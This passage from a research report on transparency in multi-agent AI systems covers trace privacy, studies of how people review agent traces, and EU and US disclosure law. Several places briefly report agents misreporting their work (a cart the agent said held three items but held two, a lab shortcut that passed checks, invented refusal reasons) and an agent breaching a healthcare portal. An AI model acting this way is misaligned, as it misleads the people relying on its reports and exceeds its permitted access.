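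According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, Anthropic faced a similar demand in another case and was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations. Few of the people in any of these logs are likely to have had anything to do with the lawsuits. Full agent traces would also have included what the agents read and what they inferred about the users.

### Keeping less, and showing less of it

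The zero-retention customers had the best protection, because a court can't order a company to hand over something it never stored. But keeping nothing would leave the homeowner without any evidence about claim 12. A more moderate approach is to give each agent only what its task requires. Search agent 2 needed to know the region, but not the homeowner's address or income. If the lead agent leaves the address and income out of the handoff, they never enter search agent 2's part of the trace, and other companies receive fewer copies of them.

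Removing details too crudely can stop agents from working. Xia and Park (2026) tested this in *SlotGuard* on transcripts of agents working with code, which often contain file paths, email addresses and access keys. Generic redaction cut the agents' success rate to 2.5%. SlotGuard instead replaces each path with a labelled slot that keeps its type and ending, and each key with a fake one in the same format. It restores the real values only inside the part of the system that the user trusts. Agents did almost as well as with the raw transcripts, and none of the 852 planted credentials leaked. However, a remark that the homeowner has just lost a job is harder to catch, because it lacks the recognisable format of a path or key.

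Consistent pseudonyms also help investigators. If "Person A" means the same person throughout a run, a developer can still see which agents received that person's details. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of privacy and fault-finding in exported traces, compared ways of removing data. With pseudonyms specific to each run, a repair program still made three repairs that it failed to make under one of the alternatives. The pseudonyms should change with each run so that a reader can't link all of one person's requests.

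Access tiers limit who can see the information that remains in the record. The homeowner might see the sources behind each claim, a developer the steps with pseudonyms in place of names, and an auditor the full record of a few selected runs. This fits OpenTelemetry's advice to store content separately from the trace. Tiers work well against curious employees, but a court can give access to people outside them. The publishers' lawyers got access to the ChatGPT logs, under controls that OpenAI says it designed to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant material.

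Deleting records on a schedule limits how much there is to find. OpenAI's usual 30 days would be too short for the homeowner, who disputes claim 12 a year after the run. The operator could delete most content after 30 days, keep the structure of the run for longer, and keep everything if the user reports a problem. It could also let the homeowner download a copy before the deadline. A court can suspend any of these schedules, as the 2025 order showed.

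Encryption stops someone who steals a copy of the record from reading it, unless they also have the key. The operator usually has the key, and a court can order the operator to use it. If only the homeowner had the key, nobody could read the record without the homeowner's consent, but the operator couldn't investigate its own faults, and losing the key would destroy the evidence. Encryption is probably most useful for deletion. If every run has its own key, destroying that key makes all encrypted copies of the run's record unreadable, including forgotten backups.

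### Publishing only the structure

An operator could also publish the graph without its contents, much like a default OpenTelemetry trace. The homeowner would learn how many agents worked on the report, but not where the $5,000 figure came from.

Even the structure can reveal private information. If the operator uses an agent called "debt-advice" only for people in financial trouble, the name alone reveals that the homeowner is one of them. Removing the name may not help, because a reader who knows the product might recognise the agent from the pattern of its calls. The arrangement of the agents may also be a trade secret. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for workflows, but their method hides only the data, not the connections. An operator worried about either risk could publish just the number of agents and the companies that ran them.

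### Redacting a record without breaking it

Redaction can remove evidence that a reader needs. In December 2025, OpenAI delivered a first version of the 20 million ChatGPT logs, with over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Judge Wang called the data "unusable", according to the News Plaintiffs. In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions, but the publishers say it still hid many of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles.

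Redaction also conflicts with tamper-evident logs, because blanking out the homeowner's address breaks the hash chain. An auditor can't tell from the mismatch whether the operator removed an address or rewrote a result.

The operator can avoid this by logging commitments instead of the data itself. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. For each field, the software picks a long random number, called a salt, and computes

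c = H(salt, value)

where H is the hash function. Suppose the lead agent had passed on the address after all. The entry for note 2 might then look like this:

| Field | Value, stored separately with its salt | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Search agent 2 | c1 |
| Homeowner's address | The full address | c2 |
| Page opened | The subsidy office's rates page | c3 |
| Year on the page | 2024 | c4 |
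| Text of the note | The maximum grant is $5,000 | c5 |

The hash chain covers only the field names and the five commitments. When the homeowner disputes claim 12, the operator gives the auditor all five commitments and the values and salts for every field except the address. The auditor recomputes the other four commitments, then the hash of the entry, and then the rest of the chain. If everything matches, the four visible values are the ones the operator logged, and the auditor has learned nothing about where the homeowner lives. Some digital identity documents use this method, called selective disclosure, to let people prove their age without giving their name.

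The salt is essential because a computer can hash millions of values a second. Without it, someone could try every address in the country until one produced c2.

How the operator divides the entry into fields determines what it can disclose later. Because the year has its own field, the operator can reveal it without revealing the rest of the note. But the operator also chooses which fields to hide, and might claim that the year is confidential. The auditor would still know that the entry has a year field and could insist on seeing it, which wouldn't be possible if the operator had deleted the whole line.

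### When only the hashes are left

Commitments also make deletion easier, because the operator can erase the address and its salt and the chain will still match. The operator could even delete all the content and keep just the hashes, but then the record could only be used to check documents that somebody else supplied.

If a web archive had saved the 2024 rates page, an auditor could hash the archived copy to check whether it was the page search agent 2 opened. The copy would have to be identical, so even a different menu or date stamp would prevent a match. There would probably be no other copy of note 2. Without the note, the auditor couldn't see that search agent 2 had left out the year, and nobody could rerun the writer with and without it.

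Erasing the salts as well would prevent even the check against the archived page. The operator could avoid this by using plain hashes for public pages, but then anyone with a copy of a page could find out whether the agents had read it, which is harmless for a page of grant rates but less so for one about bankruptcy.

The operator can make a different choice for each part of the record. If the lead agent gives search agent 2 only the region, note 2 will contain nothing personal about the homeowner, and the operator can keep that note for years after deleting the energy bill.

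## Do people find more errors when they can see how an answer was made?

Keeping note 2 for years is useful only if a reader notices the missing year. In early tests, people missed many errors in ordinary step-by-step traces of an agent's work. Better layouts made them faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that carries out tasks in a web browser. It shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

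### What people missed in an ordinary trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser. Adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Finding every tuna appetizer on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. Working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve.

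In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. As in claim 12, the agent took sensible steps but got a detail wrong that changed the figure.

In the failed pizza task, the trace showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it even though the cart contained only two. Other participants noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many looked mainly at the final result, and some investigated only if it seemed unlikely. A maximum grant of $5,000 seems plausible, so the homeowner might never open the trace.

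Participants also found the traces long and repetitive, and more agents make them longer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

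For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries of a finished run:

- A flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A citation summary explains the answer in a few sentences, with links to the relevant screenshots.
- A specification lists the requirements that the answer has to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent met, and the assumptions the agent made.

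Participants used each design to judge three answers, two of them wrong. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each design also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People took over two minutes longer with the specification than with the other designs and went back to the full trace more often. Some felt lost without the order of events. On average, participants liked the full trace least but rated it the most useful for checking an answer.

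For claim 12, a flowchart would show a search, a visit to the rates page, a draft and a citation check, all in a sensible order. A citation summary would link to the line with the $5,000 figure. Only the specification has an obvious place to state the key assumption, that the 2024 rates still apply. A person or program would still have to notice that assumption, and in the study the researchers wrote the summaries by hand.

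### Faster and more confident

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
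|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The effect size, Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary:

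g = c × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

The factor c is slightly below 1 and corrects for a tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect. For confidence when people missed an error, this gives

g = 0.962 × (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.85

The researchers treated an effect of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The minus sign on the times means people were faster with the new interface.

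Counts worked out from the published averages show that participants caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. Correct judgments rose slightly, from 35 to 37 out of 48, only because participants wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. Participants who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right when they used the new interface.

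With only 12 people, even these results are uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement. The interval for the time to catch errors includes zero, so the speed-up could be due to chance. The interval for the increase in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 judgments per interface, some of them probably by the same people. Studies this small are better for finding the kinds of mistakes people make than for measuring how often they make them.

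The setting may also have hidden a benefit, because participants could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves, which they said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life. On the other hand, the researchers prepared the ticks and highlights by hand, and an automatic version would add its own mistakes. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

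### Why a sensible process persuades

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. This is weak evidence, because the steps usually look reasonable whether the answer is right or wrong. In terms of probability,

odds after seeing the steps = odds before × P(sensible steps | right answer) / P(sensible steps | wrong answer)

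Suppose that 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong answers come from sensible-looking steps. Someone who gives an answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only about 53% after seeing sensible-looking steps. In the subsidy run, the same list of steps could have produced a correct report. The difference was the year at the top of a page, which a list of steps leaves out.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people's judgments of AI answers. The 125 participants had finished high school, but most couldn't solve the problems, which came from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Each person saw one of five displays.

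| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. In the paper's figures, however, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it didn't help people catch errors. People caught the most errors when they saw arguments on both sides, but the improvement was about seven wrong answers in a hundred and could be due to chance.

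People judged answers less accurately when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful, even though a different model had written it after the answer was finished. Feeling that you understand an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes similar findings from earlier research, in which people judged reasoning by how plausible it sounded.

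### Checking sources and checking explanations

Sources seem more useful than explanations, but they can also mislead. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust when the support behind them is weak. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog found that showing sources raised trust more than the other explanations they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. Claim 12 answers a factual question, the size of a grant, so a link beside it would probably make the wrong figure more believable.

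People's trust in an AI also doesn't always match how much they rely on it. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that links claims in answers about research papers to the evidence for them, people reported trusting the AI less, but they didn't rely on it significantly less and their confidence barely changed.

*Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) compared people who checked an answer through the agent's explanation with people who checked its sources, in an online experiment with 196 participants and a field study with 145. People who used the explanation reported lower trust and reliance but found the process more seamless. The paper also argues that expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", prompt people to check.

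Lower trust is an improvement only when the answer is wrong, so it does not by itself show that explanations protect people better. For claim 12, an explanation from the writer would probably repeat the mistake, because the writer saw only note 2. The source would be better evidence, but the homeowner might stop after finding "$5,000" on the page, as the checker did. A display would help more if it showed the homeowner what to look for. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few studies have compared tools for judging whether AI output is true, so there is little research on which display works best.

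### When an expert needs the steps

Reviewing the process can still reveal errors that checking the answer misses. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps.

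Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look plausible. The lead researcher didn't read a full log to check such work. He started with a simple plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks, so any other pattern would indicate an error.

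He could do this because he knew how flies walk and what a valid method looked like. Most homeowners don't know nearly as much about how to research a subsidy, so showing them the same steps would help much less. But they do know what year it is, so they could spot outdated rates if the display showed the year of the rates.

It also matters when people see the steps. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues tested an agent that lets people inspect and change each step as it happens. They report that the 16 participants caught errors that a later review would have missed. If the homeowner had to approve every page visit, that would defeat the purpose of delegating the research, but the lead agent could ask them one useful question at the start, such as when they plan to apply.

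### One voice or several agents?

Older research suggests that people prefer dealing with a single assistant. In *One Agent Too Many* (2024), Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues had 19 people try two voice interfaces. One sent each question to four assistants, including Alexa and Google Assistant, and played the best answer. The other made the user choose an assistant first. The first interface scored 86 out of 100 for usability and completed 71% of tasks, compared with 56 and 57% for the second. But the second made participants choose between assistants they often didn't know, including one that nobody had heard of. The result is a good reason not to make the homeowner pick a search agent, but it doesn't show whether they should be able to see afterwards which agents took part.

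People who build multi-agent systems disagree about how much of the agents' work to show users. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 of them at one large technology company for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*. Some wanted summaries for users and detailed logs for developers, and some thought it was too early to show users the inner workings. One suggested displaying the agents' messages as a group chat if they worked by conversation, and as a diagram if they followed a fixed process. Another said people usually don't care about transparency until something goes wrong.

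Developers, at least, benefit from a layered view of several agents' work. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers failed runs by a team of five agents. The developers reported an average of 2.25 failures in 20 minutes with an ordinary log, and 3.67 with DiLLS, which summarises the plan, then the actions, then the individual operations. They also agreed more with DiLLS, where all three developers who examined a run identified the same 58% of the failures reported for it, compared with 20% with the log. Some of that agreement may be because DiLLS marks the steps that failed, which directs everyone to the same ones.

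The developers' confidence also rose, from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. This is less of a concern than in the Microsoft studies because the developers already knew that the final answers were wrong, whereas the homeowner has to discover that first.

The Microsoft studies tested one system, but the main problems they found should be at least as bad with seven agents. People have more to read, and every agent adds steps that look sensible, including the checker's reassuring record that claim 12 passed. Handoffs also create mistakes that a list of steps doesn't show, such as a note that leaves out part of a page. A list of assumptions should be less affected, because it can stay short however many agents there are. None of these experiments isolated the effect of telling people how many agents worked on an answer, so there is little reason to put that number first.

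### Asking another model about the record

The homeowner could ask a model questions about the trace instead of reading it. Souza and colleagues built an agent that answers such questions for scientific workflows. It turns the user's question into a database query, using a description of the fields, a few sample values and some guidelines rather than the whole record. On 20 test questions, model judges gave GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 scores between 0.91 and 0.97 out of 1.

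In a live demonstration, a chemist asked how many atoms were in the original molecule, ethanol. The agent answered 81 instead of 9 because it had added up the atoms in every molecule in the record, including the fragments. It answered another question with the right energy value but the wrong unit. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but questions about how steps and data are connected, like the homeowner's question about claim 12, were among the hardest in the tests.

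A chemist can see that 81 is far too many atoms for ethanol, but the homeowner would have no such warning of an error. An accurate answer can also mislead. For example, if the homeowner asks whether anyone checked the $5,000 figure, the model could truthfully reply that the citation checker passed it. Each reply should include the entries it is based on, in this case the checker's result and the page the checker read. The operator should also log the question and the query, as Souza and colleagues' system does, so that an investigator can later see what the model told the homeowner.

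### What to show the homeowner

The evidence favours starting with the answer and its assumptions, and leaving the list of steps until someone asks for it. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the work behind it. For claim 12, the display could have three layers:

| When | What the homeowner sees |
|---|---|
| At once | "Up to $5,000, according to the 2024 rates. We have not confirmed this year's maximum." |
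| After one click | The saved page with the year and the amount highlighted, note 2 beside it, and a link to the subsidy office's current rates |
| On request | The seven agents and their handoffs, the searches, what the checker tested, and the full trace |

The first layer includes a reason to doubt the figure and a reason to believe it, like the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment. It also shows what the agents did not establish. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to know when an agent had failed to find something, and one participant valued the specification because the other designs made the agent look more certain than it was.

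The year has to come from the saved page because note 2 leaves it out. If the page states its year clearly, comparing it with the date of the run is simple and needs no judgment from a model.

Other assumptions are harder to detect, and a model used to find them will miss some. Hirsch and colleagues warn that mistakes in their checking method could make a system look more reliable than it is. They also left tables out of their tests, and grant rates often appear in tables. A claim with no listed assumptions should therefore not get a green tick. Any tick should be labelled with exactly what was checked, such as "this figure appears on the cited page".

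Warnings also need to be rare. With 29 of the 30 claims right, the homeowner would learn to ignore warnings if every claim had one. Passi and Singh point out that reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent. The display should warn only about specific problems, such as an old date, a missing source or two pages that disagree. An operator could test the display by planting errors like claim 12 in some reports and counting how many people catch them, since asking people how much they trust the report would reveal very little.

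## What does the law already require to be recorded or disclosed?

No EU or US law seems to require companies to show users the agent chain, so an operator that let the homeowner see the seven agents and their handoffs would probably be doing so by choice. The law imposes three narrower duties: to keep logs, to tell people they are dealing with AI, and to explain certain decisions. A company can owe one of these duties without owing the others.

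The EU has rules on all three, but some do not apply yet. The table gives the position on 6 December 2026.

| Duty | EU rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text | AI Act, Article 50(2) | Applies since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
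| Explain a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear |
| Explain a decision | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Applies since 2018 |

### Keeping logs

The AI Act's logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit assessment and decisions on public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their working life. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act lists the minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the database searched. It has no such list for other high-risk systems, so a bank could log every handoff between its agents, or only each agent's output, and argue that either met the requirement.

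Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the business that uses it. The duty covers only logs under their control and lasts at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If a bank's system relies on another company's agent, Article 25 requires the system's provider and that supplier to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs to comply. That agreement could cover the supplier's records of its own agents. Under Article 21, the authorities can request a provider's logs, but the Act gives no such right to the person whose loan the bank refused.

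None of these rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses postponed to December 2027. Even then, a system whose type and model was already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly. What counts as a significant change is unclear for a team of agents, whose operator may replace a model or rewrite instructions every few weeks.

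By contrast, the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as the data's purpose requires. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place, and the six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no fixed maximum, so an operator could justify keeping a record until the deadline for legal claims has passed. Keeping every customer's energy bill for years in case the bills prove useful would be much harder to justify.

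The law may not help the homeowner, who disputes claim 12 a year after the run. A research report on grants is not a high-risk use, so the operator need not keep logs. Even if it were, the six-month minimum would have expired. Storage limitation would not stop the operator from keeping note 2 if the note contains no personal data.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that interact directly with people to disclose that they are AI, unless that is obvious. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks therefore have to tell customers about their chatbots, even though the rules on credit assessment are postponed.

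One notice is probably enough for the whole subsidy report, because the homeowner interacts only with the product and not with the search agents. But if search agent 4 phoned installers to ask about prices, the people who answered would also have to know that they were talking to AI.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect. According to the law firm Cobalt, the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and its AI Office has a voluntary code of practice on marking. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. The mark has to show that AI generated the content, but it doesn't have to show how many agents or companies contributed.

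### Explaining a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to a right to know how AI was used. It covers decisions that rely on a high-risk system and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. According to *Article 113*, which sets the dates, the postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027.

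The GDPR gives people a more dependable right. Article 15 lets anyone ask a company for a copy of their personal data and for details of where it came from and who received it. If the company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

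A seven-agent trace would therefore probably fail the Court's test if a company sent it without further explanation. The Court suggested that the company could instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company using an ordinary scoring formula can calculate this exactly, but one using language models would have to rerun them several times with the altered data.

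Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. An operator could use the same procedure to protect its agents' instructions, but couldn't refuse every request by calling the whole system secret.

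In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company whose agent scores applicants for a bank might therefore have to explain the score, even though the bank sends the refusal.

### United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act or the GDPR, so a person's rights depend on the state and the type of decision. California's privacy regulator has rules on technology that replaces, or nearly replaces, human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business must give notice before using it, usually offer a way to opt out, and explain on request how it processed the person's data and used the output. The business can leave out trade secrets and, unlike under the EU ruling, does not have to submit them to an authority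 first. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

These rules will do little to help most people who are refused a bank loan, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That Act covers most of what a bank collects from loan applicants.

The applicant's main protection is an older federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify the applicant of a refusal within 30 days, and must either give the specific reasons or say how to get them. One of the regulation's sample reasons is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." For consumer loans, the lender must also keep the application and any recorded information used to evaluate it for 25 months, over four times the AI Act's minimum. Notes about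 the applicant that agents passed to one another would arguably count as recorded information.

California also prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The subsidy product would easily comply because it openly presents itself as AI.

The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act or respond without a person reviewing each action. Using such agents to form a contract does not invalidate it, provided their actions are legally attributable to the person bound by it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, has similar provisions. If the lead agent ordered a heat pump for the homeowner, these laws would stop either side from rejecting the contract merely because software had made it. Neither law requires a record of which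 agents took part.

### Who answers for the mistake

A Canadian case shows that a customer may not need to know which agents produced an answer to hold a company responsible for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on Air Canada's website said the opposite. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

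Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation was enough evidence for the tribunal. It did not need to know which part of the software had produced the wrong answer, because Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. Similarly, the homeowner could hold the operator responsible for the report without establishing whether search agent 2 or the checker was to blame. The record of the agents' work would matter more if the operator tried to recover the money from a supplier.

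The homeowner's case would still be harder to win, because Air Canada was describing its own fares, while the operator was describing somebody else's grant, possibly with a warning to check the figures. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. California has since moved partly in the same direction. As of January 2026, companies that develop or use AI there can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

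Australia may soon require companies to report incidents involving agents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal linked to the country's healthcare system, and the public did not learn of it until September. A parliamentary committee then advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A separate government review recommended considering whether to make companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents by set deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

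The government accepted the review in November, but this created no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. The committee's final report, published later that month, makes more than 40 recommendations and supports a new AI safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. None of these recommendations is law yet. Compulsory incident reports might give officials part of an agent's record after a serious failure, but one wrong figure in a private report would probably not count as one.

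### What the homeowner could obtain

Suppose the homeowner lives in the EU and, in a separate case, an EU bank uses four agents to assess a loan application. One reads the applicant's bank statements, another gets a credit score from an outside company, a third weighs the two, and a fourth drafts the refusal. The table shows what the homeowner and the loan applicant could each probably obtain.

| Information | Homeowner with the wrong report | Applicant refused a loan |
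|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI was involved | Yes, unless it is obvious | Yes, if the decision was fully automated |
| Their personal data in the trace | Yes | Yes, with some limits |
| Names of companies that received that data | Usually | Usually |
| An explanation of the result | No | Yes, if the decision was fully automated |
| The number and order of the agents | No | No |

The homeowner's right of access under the GDPR mostly leaves out the parts of the record that show how the answer was produced. The operator would have to provide a copy of the address, the income, the energy bill and any note recording a guess that someone in the house is ill. Note 2 and the 2024 rates page are about a grant, not about the homeowner, so the GDPR does not cover them. The operator also doesn't have to explain claim 12, because a research report is not a decision about the person who asked for it.

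The list of companies is the closest the homeowner could get to the agent chain. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that people can normally insist on the names of those who received their data, not just general categories. If the lead agent had sent the homeowner's address to the installers' company, the operator would have to name that company. But if the lead agent had sent only the region, with nothing to identify the homeowner, the operator could leave the company off the list. The homeowner would then know less about who worked on the report because their personal data had been handled carefully.

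A lawsuit could uncover more, since courts can order companies to produce relevant documents, as they did with ChatGPT's logs. But a loss of $1,500 rarely justifies a long legal fight over a trace. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also let courts order companies to disclose evidence. They would not help here because they cover injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses.

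### What the loan applicant could obtain

The applicant has much stronger rights because the agents' work led to a decision about a person. If nobody at the bank meaningfully reviewed the refusal, the applicant could demand an explanation under the GDPR, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. The bank might explain that it would have approved the application if the applicant had earned €300 more a month, but it would not have to disclose that four agents had worked on the application.

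A bank could try to avoid this duty by having an employee approve each refusal, but the *SCHUFA* reasoning suggests that the decision could still count as automated if the employee accepted whatever the agents recommended. The employee's role matters less under the EU's new consumer credit rules, which member countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. These rules give applicants a right to a human explanation and review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if it isn't fully automated.

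In the United States, the bank would have to give specific reasons and, if it had relied on a credit report, name the agency that supplied it. That would identify one company in the chain, but not the AI agents that used its report.

The reasons themselves are a greater problem for a bank that uses agents. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. The drafting agent might write "insufficient income" because it sounds plausible, when the refusal depended on a missed payment that another agent found. Because that reason would be the agent's own account, the bank would have to check it, for example by rerunning the assessment with a higher income to see whether the application was still refused.

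## Should users have a right to see the agent chain?

The refused loan applicant could get the reasons for the decision, but not the number of agents or what each one did. Whether people should be entitled to more depends on what "seeing the agent chain" means. It could mean any of five rights, and someone can consistently support one and oppose the others.

| Right | What the homeowner would get |
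|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that several agents, or outside companies, worked on the report |
| Names | The models used and the companies that ran them |
| Claim history | The sources and steps behind one claim, such as claim 12 |
| Full trace | Every prompt, reply, tool call and result |
| Preserved record | Nothing directly, but the operator has to keep a record that an auditor or court can open |

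A company can offer any of these voluntarily. If one of them is a right, the company must provide it even when it would rather not, and that obligation needs a justification. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh borrows a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, it must do so better than the alternatives, and the burdens it imposes must be ones that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

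### Contesting decisions and planning ahead

Vredenburgh writes about decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies, not about teams of agents, but the argument is a good starting point. It has four steps:

1. People have a strong interest in influencing the rules that govern them, planning around those rules, and getting mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid.
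3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
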